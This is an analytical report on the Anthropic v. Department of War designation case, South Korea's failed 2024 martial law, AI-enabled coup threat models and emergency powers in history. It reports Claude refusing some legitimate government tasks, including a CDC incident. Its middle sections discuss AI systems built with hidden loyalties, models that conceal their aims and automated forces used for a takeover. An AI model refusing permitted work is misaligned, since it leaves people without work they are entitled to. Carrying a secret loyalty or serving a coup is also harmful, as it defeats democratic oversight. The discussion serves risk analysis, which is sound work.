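Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in Washington, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply chain risk. The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* mistakenly describes her as arguing that it did.

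The case depended largely on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word should be read in light of the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so requires bad intent. The majority read it as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, for any reason. On that reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating the model. RedState quotes Katsas as saying he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the majority considered the company's reasons irrelevant.

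The majority then found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas thought it reasonable to fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after deployment. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

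The evidence of refusals looks weak. In an incident that the government raised repeatedly in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. This shows that training can interfere with legitimate government work, but not that Claude Gov would fail in combat.

Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon could have chosen a milder measure. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. The court also held that the need to act quickly justified hearing Anthropic's objections only after the decision. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president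 and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the competing risks.

Henderson thought Congress had meant to stop hostile and deceptive acts, such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and not safety restrictions that a company openly builds into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. At the hearing in May, she had called the decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

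Her concern applies well beyond AI. The National Law Review points out that a software company able to cut off customers who don't pay could now count as a supply chain risk, because it could "deny" the government access. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling could turn a defence against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA is a trade group for technology companies and filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result.

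### Why the two courts disagreed about motive

Both rulings can be correct readings of the two laws, since "an adversary" is a narrower term than "any person". They are much harder to reconcile on speech.

The majority in Washington relied on the order of events, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years, and the Pentagon had still given it a large contract. The talks continued even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for safeguards on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the clause, so the court concluded that it acted because of the contract dispute. Henderson did not decide this question, because she thought the law did not authorise the designation.

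The Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and its two limits for nearly as long, which suggests that neither alone prompted it to act. The change came in late February, when Anthropic publicly refused a direct demand. Because the refusal and the publicity came together, their effects cannot be separated by timing alone.

The breadth of the response is better evidence. A department that distrusts a supplier has good reason to remove its product from military systems, but no obvious reason to stop the housing finance regulator from using it or to forbid an aircraft maker to use it for civilian work. Lin judged these broader orders along with the designation, whereas the D.C. Circuit judged only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. The government's lawyers seem to have recognised this problem. They told the California court that the section 3252 designation would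 not stop contractors from using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, though Hegseth had announced the opposite.

### After the rulings

The exclusion remains in force. Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take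 the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though the D.C. Circuit noted reports that the company's value had risen above $900 billion. A smaller company with one large government customer could not have afforded to refuse as Anthropic did. The government has kept working with Anthropic in other areas. In April, White House officials discussed cooperation on its Mythos model, and press reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

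### What rival companies accepted

The Pentagon had other suppliers. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful uses" for classified work a few days before the deadline, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

OpenAI says its contract allows all lawful purposes but does not let the model direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI said it had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. In a memo to staff that soon leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

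OpenAI's terms cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's, but the limit on weapons follows the government's rules, so it would loosen if the Pentagon loosened its policy. The Pentagon probably found these terms easier to accept because they leave the decision with officials. Some OpenAI employees disagreed with the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and, together with Google employees, filed a brief supporting the company.

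Anthropic's refusal therefore kept its product out of uses it opposed, at least formally, but did not stop the government from pursuing those uses with another company's product.

### What American law requires

No American law bans autonomous weapons. The main rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, so a commander who decides where and when to release a drone, and what kinds of target it may hit, could satisfy the rule.

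Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use in the field. The exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases against sudden attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive is a policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Laws require the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes to the directive and to report regularly on the autonomous weapons it approves, but these laws do not limit the weapons.

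The rules on purchased data are looser still, since intelligence agencies hold that they need no warrant for data they buy from brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it had bought phone location data that included Americans' data. The National Security Agency later acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet use. In 2024 the intelligence agencies adopted a common framework with extra safeguards for sensitive purchases, but agencies apply it themselves and do not need a judge's approval. So "all lawful uses" could include much of what most people would call mass surveillance.

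### Whether Congress should decide

Some of Anthropic's supporters think the company should never have had to make this decision. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the California ruling but objected to letting military officials and an AI company settle the limits of surveillance in private. He blamed Congress for leaving people's privacy to the whims of private companies.

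Unlike a contract, a law would bind every supplier and any model the government built itself. It would last until Congress repealed it, while a company can change its terms when profits fall or a new chief executive takes over. It would also address the government's main objection, because elected officials would set the limit. The Pentagon would not need to change its clause, since any use Congress had forbidden would no longer be lawful.

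It is hard to get Congress to act, and then to get the executive to obey in secret programmes. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never voted on the bill. A bill now before the Senate deals with incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Incident reports could help Congress learn when a model fails, but they can't replace rules on surveillance that works as intended.

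## South Korea's failed martial law of 2024 and the risk of AI-enabled coups

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to parliament. Many of the officers, officials and soldiers he relied on refused his orders or carried them out slowly, and he gave up after six hours. He could not replace them quickly, whereas another AI company announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic turning down its terms. If machines had done the jobs of Yoon's officers, officials and soldiers, his attempt to impose martial law might have succeeded.

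Yoon attempted a self-coup, in which a leader already in office seizes powers the law denies them. He had narrowly won the presidency in 2022, but the opposition controlled the National Assembly. *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, a translation of the Constitutional Court's later verdict on Yoon, counts 22 impeachment motions against his officials and describes a long fight over the budget.

President Yoon Suk Yeol had been considering martial law for months before he declared it. In March 2024 he reportedly told senior officials over dinner that he meant to declare it soon, and his defence minister and intelligence chief objected. By September he had made Kim Yong-hyun, who had attended the same high school, defence minister. At his confirmation hearing, Kim called talk of martial law out of date and asked whether the army would even obey.

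An appeals court found that Yoon had also sent drones into North Korea to provoke a reaction he could use as a pretext for the decree, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). His lawyers say the flights were a response to North Korean balloons carrying rubbish.

### The night of 3 December

At 10:17 p.m. Yoon met some of his ministers for five minutes. Several later testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). At 10:27 he declared martial law on television, blaming North Korean communists and "anti-state forces" at home. Three minutes later Kim warned military commanders by video link that he would punish disobedience. At about 11:25 the army chief issued a decree that banned all political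 activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control.

The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if more than half of the Assembly's 300 members vote to end it. Lawmakers hurried to the building to vote, and Yoon sent police and soldiers to stop them.

Police had closed the gates by about 11:04. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcast his journey live from his car, asked citizens to come and help, and climbed over a fence to get in. *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024) describes protesters surrounding an armoured vehicle until police cleared a path for it. By around midnight more than 150 lawmakers had reached the parliament, but many struggled to enter the main chamber.

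The special forces were late because the Capital Defense Command held up their helicopters, which had to cross restricted airspace over Seoul. From 10:48 the Command repeatedly refused permission because it did not know the purpose of the flights. It relented at 11:31, and the helicopters approached at about 11:50.

Soldiers smashed a window and entered the main building at 12:24 a.m., according to The Korea Times (2024). Staff blocked the corridors with furniture and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. Inside the chamber, lawmakers shouted at the speaker, Woo Won-shik, to hurry because the soldiers were coming, but he urged patience, according to To Vima's *The six hours of chaos that dragged South Korea into martial law*.

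Between about 12:40 and 12:50 a.m., Yoon ordered the head of the special forces, Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. Kwak kept his troops out of the chamber. At 1:02 the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, with 18 members of Yoon's own party voting in favour. Soldiers began to leave within minutes. Yoon accepted the vote on television at 4:27, and his cabinet lifted martial law three minutes later.

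### Who refused, and how much it mattered

| Who | What Yoon's side wanted | What they did | Did the vote depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers controlling Seoul's airspace | Immediate clearance for the helicopters | Withheld it for 43 minutes | Probably |
| Head of the special forces | Remove lawmakers from the chamber | Kept troops out and gave individual soldiers no live ammunition | Probably |
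| Soldiers at the Assembly | Take control of the building | Moved slowly and used little force | Probably |
| Deputy head of the intelligence service | Help with arresting politicians | Refused | Perhaps |
| National police chief | Track politicians' locations | Ignored the request because there were no warrants | Perhaps |
| Fire service chiefs | Help cut power and water to critical media | Took no action | Probably not |
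| Troops sent to the election commission | Seize its computer servers | Stopped at rest areas and ate noodles in a shop | No |

The delay in granting airspace clearance may have mattered most, though the officers seem to have been following procedure rather than defying anyone. With immediate clearance, the helicopters could have arrived at about 11:07, long before enough lawmakers were there to vote.

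The motion to lift martial law also passed by a small margin. It needed 151 votes and got 190, so it would have failed if the police had kept out another 40 lawmakers. After six calls from Yoon, the police chief ordered a complete blockade, though he ignored a request to track politicians. Some of his officers seemed unsure what to do, and lawmakers got past them.

Much of the evidence about private orders comes from officers who faced prosecution and had good reason to stress their reluctance. The Constitutional Court nonetheless accepted that soldiers and police carried out their orders passively, and found that this and citizens' resistance allowed the Assembly to vote so quickly.

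Soldiers do not always refuse such orders. In May 1980 South Korean soldiers obeyed a military ruler, Chun Doo-hwan, and killed well over a hundred people in the city of Gwangju. A court convicted Chun in 1996. The officers of 2024 therefore knew that such orders could lead to killings and that they might go to prison for obeying them. Yoon's secrecy may have made them more reluctant. Superiors had told some units to expect trouble with North Korea, and most soldiers learned where they were going only on the way.

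### What the courts decided

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025, rejecting his argument that martial law had been only a warning to the opposition. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Kim received 30 years. The judge found that Yoon had meant to hold unchecked power for a considerable time, according to News Ghana's *South Korea Jails Former President for Life Over Martial Law*. An appeals court will rule on Yoon's life sentence on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

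One of Yoon's prison sentences became final in July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld seven years for ignoring the cabinet's right to deliberate, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using presidential guards to resist arrest. An appeals court cut his separate sentence over the drone flights from 30 years to 23 on 4 December.

The courts have found it harder to judge the officials around Yoon. On 19 November the Supreme Court called the decree "unconstitutional and unlawful" but overturned the 15-year sentence of the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea court orders retrial of ex-PM Han in martial law case*. The justices split nine to three, according to WFTV's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. The majority thought prosecutors had not proved that Han meant to help Yoon when he proposed a cabinet meeting.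 They did not overturn the finding that he later discussed cutting off water and electricity to critical media. The former interior minister, Lee Sang-min, is awaiting a ruling on his nine-year sentence, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court to rule on ex-PM Han's insurrection case Thursday* (2026).

Courts depend on people's cooperation too. When investigators came to arrest Yoon on 3 January 2025, about 200 presidential guards and soldiers blocked them. The investigators arrested him on 15 January, when most of the guards stood aside.

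### Why AI could remove the power to refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the premise that even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running. Because any of them can refuse, power is spread through society. AI that could do all their work would let a ruler govern without their consent.

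The argument depends on AI far more capable than today's, which would surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. It also depends on robots that could replace soldiers completely. Forethought identifies three things that would make a coup more likely if such systems existed.

One risk is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A president has to earn the loyalty of human staff and can lose it overnight, but might be able to have machines built to obey. This could happen without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army hurrying to match a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that it might be legal under current American law to program military robots simply to follow the president's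 instructions.

Another danger is hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an army or a ministry but secretly serves someone else. Forethought thinks a senior executive of an AI company is the most likely culprit, because the company's AI would help build its successors and could pass the loyalty to them. Researchers have already built experimental models that conceal their aims, but Forethought concedes that it would currently be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing.

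The remaining factor is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. If only a few people had it, they could plan, persuade and hack far better than the courts, journalists and legislators who might oppose them. This concentration could arise if only one company can afford to build the next system, or if a government takes over the research and keeps it secret. A leader with such an advantage could gradually weaken a democracy without replacing any human soldiers with AI.

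These factors can reinforce one another. For example, an executive whose staff were all obedient AI systems would have no human engineers to report a hidden loyalty.

History lends some support to the claim about soldiers. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Elected leaders who remove the limits on their own power, as in Venezuela, threaten democracies more often than coups do. An automated army would give such leaders force they now lack.

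### The same night with machines

Suppose that in 2024 Yoon had used drones and robots programmed to obey him instead of special forces, and that software he controlled had managed the airspace, operated the gates and directed the search for politicians.

If robots had replaced the soldiers, they would have reached the Assembly shortly after 11 p.m. and stopped lawmakers at the fence, while software located the 14 people on the defence minister's list. No reluctant general would have stood in the way of an order to empty the chamber. On the actual night, an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and shouted "Aren't you ashamed?", and he backed away, which a robot would have done only if someone had designed it to.

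Yoon deployed about 1,580 troops, roughly a third of 1 per cent of South Korea's active forces, so he would not have needed to automate the whole army to replace them.

If Yoon had deployed machines that obeyed only him instead of soldiers, the Assembly would still have had the legal right to end martial law, and the courts could still have ruled against him. But the Assembly's vote at 1:02 a.m. had force because commanders treated it as binding and withdrew. The machines would have stayed until Yoon recalled them. The court rulings would have been similarly hard to enforce if robots had guarded his house in January.

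The safeguards that relied on other people would have held up better. Crowds could still have filled the streets, journalists could have kept broadcasting as long as the power stayed on, and unions could have gone on strike. None of this would have removed the machines from the building that night, but it could have made it hard for Yoon to govern the next week.

Automation might even have strengthened one check. The officers in charge of the airspace gave in and granted clearance after 43 minutes, but software that required a stated and verified purpose could have blocked the flights all night. That would have protected the Assembly only if Yoon could not change the rule.

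### What officers think other officers will do

The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains the failure of coups differently. In *Seizing Power*, which Davidson draws on in the interview, he argues that a military coup is mainly a struggle over expectations. Few soldiers want to fight one another, so most try to join the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, other soldiers may believe the claim and join them, allowing the coup to succeed.

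A small calculation shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose an officer loses 10 points by ending up on the losing side and 2 points by helping a coup they dislike. If the coup has a chance *p* of success, the officer's expected loss is 2 + 10(1 − *p*) from joining it and 10*p* from opposing it. The officer therefore joins once *p* is above 60 per cent. For an officer who dislikes the coup three times as much, the threshold is 80 per cent. Most of an army could therefore dislike a coup and still go along with it if they thought it was likely enough to succeed.

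Yoon never created the expectation that he would succeed. The leader of his own party quickly condemned the decree, and television and livestreams showed lawmakers getting into the building. Some soldiers may have held back because they thought he would lose rather than out of conscience. The evidence cannot separate the two motives, and many soldiers probably had both.

Singh's account explains how a small loyal force could be enough for a coup, so automation could be dangerous even if a ruler with loyal machines still had to convince the human part of the army. Davidson argues that a coup could succeed if 10 per cent of an automated army served the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Loyal machines would also be more convincing than loyal soldiers, because no officer would expect them to change sides. If every commander relied on the same AI for advice,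 whoever controlled it could make the whole army believe the coup had already succeeded.

### Repairs, rival services and lawful machines

Machines need electricity, spare parts and people to repair them, and those people can go on strike. This is a good reason to doubt that a ruler could keep power with machines alone, but a weaker reason to doubt that a ruler could seize power that way. Yoon's attempt lasted six hours, and a shortage of parts would not have mattered in that time.

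Strikes and public anger work over months. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that had to return the country to more democratic rule because too much of society would not cooperate, but argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace the people who refused. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 with mass production. It admits that robots need significant technical progress before they could do these jobs, so until then even a ruler with an automated army would still need human workers such as electricians.

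Rivalry between armed services can also stop a coup. In Seoul, officers of one command delayed the troops of another. To preserve such divisions after automation, Forethought recommends that each service buy its AI from a different company and that no single person be able to command enough machines for a coup. The divisions would give less protection if one company was so far ahead that all the services used its models, since a hidden loyalty or a security flaw could then affect them all. Rival services also have to act, because their division gives no protection if the navy's machines wait for instructions while the army's surround parliament.

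The most hopeful objection is that engineers could also build military AI to refuse unlawful orders, which might deter a coup if everyone knew the AI would refuse. Such AI might even refuse orders like those that soldiers obeyed at Gwangju in 1980, when they killed civilian protesters.

It is difficult to decide what is lawful in the middle of the night. South Korea's president has the power to declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court needed time to rule on Yoon's use of it. It took 111 days, according to the judge Eungi Hong in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. An AI system could not have waited that long. But Yoon's most important order was easy to judge. Even under martial law he had no authority to suspend the Assembly, and Kwak saw within minutes that dragging out its members was illegal. An AI system that refused only such flagrantly illegal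 orders would have been enough to save the vote.

A leader might still remove the safeguard before using the machines. Forethought replies that some safeguards are beyond one person's control. For example, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. Others would be awkward to remove if they had few drawbacks and other powerful people had come to rely on them. Many leaders may also be opportunists who would attempt a coup only if it looked easy.

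Yoon does not fit that last description, since he spent months preparing and replaced a defence minister who had objected. The reply about suppliers looks weaker after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could not rewrite the company's terms, but it could exclude the company and turn to a rival. A limit on military AI is much harder to remove if every supplier has to include it.

### What AI progress has changed by late 2026

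Since Forethought published its argument in April 2025, AI has become much better at office work and hacking but has improved less at the physical work of a coup. Ukraine's most autonomous drones still need people to launch them and usually to choose their targets, and no army has robots that could take over a defended building and remove 190 people from it. The jobs of Kwak and his soldiers are therefore among the last that a plotter could automate.

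The police chief refused to track politicians without warrants, but police in China already use software to follow people through their phones and train bookings. A government with a similar system could find its opponents with a few technicians. It could also use language models to draft decrees, sort through intercepted messages and answer critics online, which would leave fewer officials who could object or warn the press.

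Exclusive access has also become less hypothetical. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it to selected organisations to strengthen their defences. That was probably a sensible precaution, but it meant that a private company decided who could use a tool that would interest any government. Access was still far from exclusive in Forethought's sense, because the selected organisations included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase.

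The AI industry has not narrowed to a single project either. Forethought noted in 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. The same three companies make the strongest public models today. Competition among them makes it harder for one executive or president to gain a decisive lead, but it would not stop a president who controlled the army's machines from using them.

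## How emergencies have become lasting rule: Germany in 1933 and later cases

President Yoon's martial law in South Korea lasted six hours, and one of its weaknesses was that nobody could see an emergency. Adolf Hitler had a visible one when fire gutted the Reichstag four weeks after he became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933. By August 1934, nobody in the German state had the legal power to remove him.

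### The fire and the decree of the next day

Article 48 of Germany's constitution already let the president rule by decree in a crisis and suspend seven basic rights, though the Reichstag could cancel a decree by majority vote. Presidents used this power heavily. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while the president issued about 60 emergency decrees, so Germans were used to rule by decree before Hitler took office.

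On 27 February 1933 a Dutchman, Marinus van der Lubbe, set fire to the parliament building, and the government falsely blamed a Communist plot, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Reichstag Fire Decree*. Deutsche Welle notes that historians still debate whether the Nazis were involved. The answer would change little about what followed, because on 4 February the government had already restricted the press and authorised the police to ban political meetings.

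President Hindenburg signed the fire decree on 28 February. It suspended all seven rights "until further notice", including personal liberty, free speech, assembly and the privacy of letters and telephone calls (*Decree of the Reich President for the Protection of the People*, German History in Documents and Images). The police could hold opponents without charge. The decree also let the national government "temporarily" take over any state that failed to keep order, which mattered because the states ran most of the police.

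The Reichstag could not cancel the decree at first, because Hindenburg had dissolved it on 1 February at Hitler's request. In the election of 5 March the Nazis won 43.9 per cent of the vote and their nationalist partners 8 per cent. That gave the government just enough seats to block any attempt to cancel the decree, and the seven rights stayed suspended until 1945.

### The Enabling Act and its broken limits

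The Enabling Act of 23 March let the cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that broke the constitution. It needed a two-thirds majority and passed by 444 votes to 94 while armed Nazis stood in the chamber. Only the Social Democrats voted against it. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act* counts 107 members whom the Nazis kept away, 81 of them Communists and 26 Social Democrats.

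Those absences did not decide the vote, because the Act would still have had 69 per cent if all 107 absentees had attended and voted no. If the Catholic Centre Party had also switched its 73 or so votes to no, support would have dropped to 58 per cent. The Centre voted yes after Hitler promised to use the new power only in emergencies.

| Date | Measure | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 1933 | Fire decree | Seven basic rights |
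| 23 March 1933 | Enabling Act | Parliament's control over legislation |
| 31 March 1933 | Law on the states | The states' self-government |
| 30 January 1934 | Reich Restructuring Act | The state parliaments |
| 14 February 1934 | Abolition of the Reichsrat | The states' chamber in the national legislature |
| August 1934 | Merger of president and chancellor | The only office that could dismiss Hitler |

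On paper, the Enabling Act had strict limits. Its text, published by German History in Documents and Images as *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*, barred the cabinet from affecting the Reichstag or Reichsrat as institutions and preserved the president's powers. The Act would expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another cabinet replaced the one then in office.

The Enabling Act's protection for the Reichsrat lasted less than eleven months, and its protection for the president's powers less than seventeen. The government had some legal cover for these changes, since by January 1934 an all-Nazi Reichstag had passed a law letting it rewrite the constitution. The Reichstag extended the Enabling Act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it indefinitely by decree in 1943, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Extension of the “Enabling Act”*. In those years the Reichstag passed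 seven laws and the government 986, by the count in the Bundestag's *National Socialism (1933–1945)*.

Most judges did not object because they thought the process legitimate. The Supreme Court accepted the vote on the Enabling Act and overlooked the missing members. The army swore an oath to Hitler personally after Hindenburg died. The Act's expiry date did not limit Hitler's power because, by the time it arrived, the members voting on renewal owed him their seats.

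### Britain's postponed elections

Britain also suspended a basic democratic right in an emergency. The Parliament elected in 1935 could legally sit until November 1940, when German aircraft were bombing London almost every night. Herbert Morrison, the home secretary, asked the Commons to extend Parliament's term by a year. He said that an election would be exceedingly difficult though not impossible, and that any further delay would need a new bill (Hansard, 1940).

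A year later Morrison asked for another extension. He said the government had considered taking a power to extend Parliament by order, with the House's approval, but had decided the matter was too important for anything less than a full Act. The Liberal MP Percy Harris supported the bill but complained, in Hansard (1941), that "we are re-electing ourselves", and that MPs had less right to speak for the people with every year that passed. The House of Lords also had to agree. It had lost most of its power to block bills in 1911, but TheArticle points out that it kept an absolute veto over any bill to prolong a parliament.

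Parliament passed five of these one-year extensions. In the debate on the last one, in October 1944, Winston Churchill said it would be wrong to prolong that Parliament beyond the war with Germany. Nobody under 30 had ever voted in a general election, and he called a delay of two or three more years "a very serious constitutional lapse" (Hansard (1944)).

Churchill wavered after Germany surrendered in May 1945. He asked the Labour Party to stay in his coalition until Japan was beaten, and suggested a referendum on prolonging Parliament again. Labour's leader, Clement Attlee, refused, and the country voted in July. Churchill's principles probably helped bring about the election, but so did the presence of a rival party that could end the coalition by leaving it.

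Other wartime powers lasted longer. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 and kept them until 1952. The police had got used to demanding them routinely, and the government abolished the cards only after a driver, Clarence Willcock, refused to show his and a senior judge criticised the practice.

### Renewals in the United States, India and El Salvador

In the United States, a president can keep a national emergency in force with very little effort. President George W. Bush declared one on 14 September 2001, three days after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington. The declaration gave him extra authority to mobilise troops. By law, such an emergency lapses each year unless the president publishes a notice in the 90 days before its anniversary, according to a presidential letter published by The American Presidency Project. The notice can be very short. The only justification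 in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks* (2025) is that the terrorist threat continues.

Every president since George W. Bush has renewed the national emergency declared after the September 11 attacks. Donald Trump signed the twenty-fifth renewal in September 2026, according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. The article quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, on a related order that lets the government sanction terrorists. She wrote that nobody decided the order should be permanent, but that letting it lapse was unthinkable, and that presidents have since stretched its powers to cover Venezuela and fentanyl. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the vote. In 2019, Congress voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he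 vetoed the measure and Congress lacked the two-thirds majority to override him.

The US national emergency declared in 2001 has lasted twice as long as Hitler's rule, but it has not entrenched anyone in power, and the presidency has changed party four times since. An emergency can become legally permanent while elections continue. It becomes dangerous when emergency powers can be used against the people who could vote the ruler out.

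India came closer to that. In June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared an emergency, jailed tens of thousands of opponents and censored the press, and the parliament she controlled postponed the next election. In January 1977 she called an election, which she lost. One common explanation is that her own censorship had hidden how unpopular she was. If so, the dictator's dilemma worked in the public's favour.

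El Salvador's emergency looks more like Germany's. After gangs killed 62 people in one day in March 2022, the legislature suspended several rights for 30 days. The legislature, where President Nayib Bukele's party held a large majority, then renewed the suspension every month for more than three years, while the police arrested over 80,000 people. In 2025 it also removed the limit on presidential re-election. Bukele is very popular because murders have fallen sharply, so nobody yet knows whether Salvadorans could remove him if they wanted to.

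### How often emergencies damage democracy

These cases are famous because something went wrong or nearly did, so they are weak evidence of how emergencies usually end. About 90 per cent of constitutions have rules for emergencies, and at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. At least 125 governments declared one over Covid. Most of those countries did not become dictatorships.

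On average, states of emergency still seem to harm democracy. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to decline during a state of emergency. If the normal risk were 4 per cent a year, for example, it would rise to 7 per cent. This may be partly because leaders who already mean to weaken democracy are quicker to declare emergencies.

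The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2021) tried to get round that problem in *Emergencies* by studying natural disasters, because politicians can't choose when those happen. They found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in disasters. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also found that basic rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency, and that the rights people need for political activity suffered badly in autocracies.

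Although the disasters were random, the countries' constitutions were not, so something else may explain the deaths. A country with weak institutions might both grant generous emergency powers and run its rescue services badly, in which case the constitution would have little to do with the deaths. The idea that governments use disasters as a pretext is a guess about motive, and the death figures cannot confirm it.

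The difficulty is greater with terrorism, because terrorists do choose when to attack. In *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) studied 79 countries and found that declaring an emergency generally led to substantially more repression, and that countries already under an emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks. Governments declared fewer emergencies in election years, presumably because they expected voters to disapprove.

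Constitutional rules restrain some governments. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022, *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*) classified 853 emergency declarations and judged 115 (13 per cent) unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Surprisingly, declarations were also more often unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them, perhaps because stricter rules give governments more requirements to violate.

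### Storms and island states

*Storm Autocracies* (2022), by Muhammad Habibur Rahman, Nejat Anbarci and Mehmet Ulubaşoğlu, compares the quality of democracy in island countries before and after severe storms between 1950 and 2020. Islands suit this design because storms strike them often, the timing is unrelated to politics, and the effects seldom spread across a land border to a neighbouring country.

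A storm lowered a country's score on a standard scale of democracy by about 4 per cent in the following year. The proposed explanation is that people need help after a storm and may rebel if they don't get it, so the government hands out relief while tightening its control, and people who depend on the relief put up with the control.

The scale has 21 points, so a fall of 4 per cent is less than one point, too little for a single storm to turn a democracy into a dictatorship. The study is still the best evidence that disasters themselves, and not just bad leaders who happen to be in office, push governments towards autocracy.

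### Why regimes born in violence last

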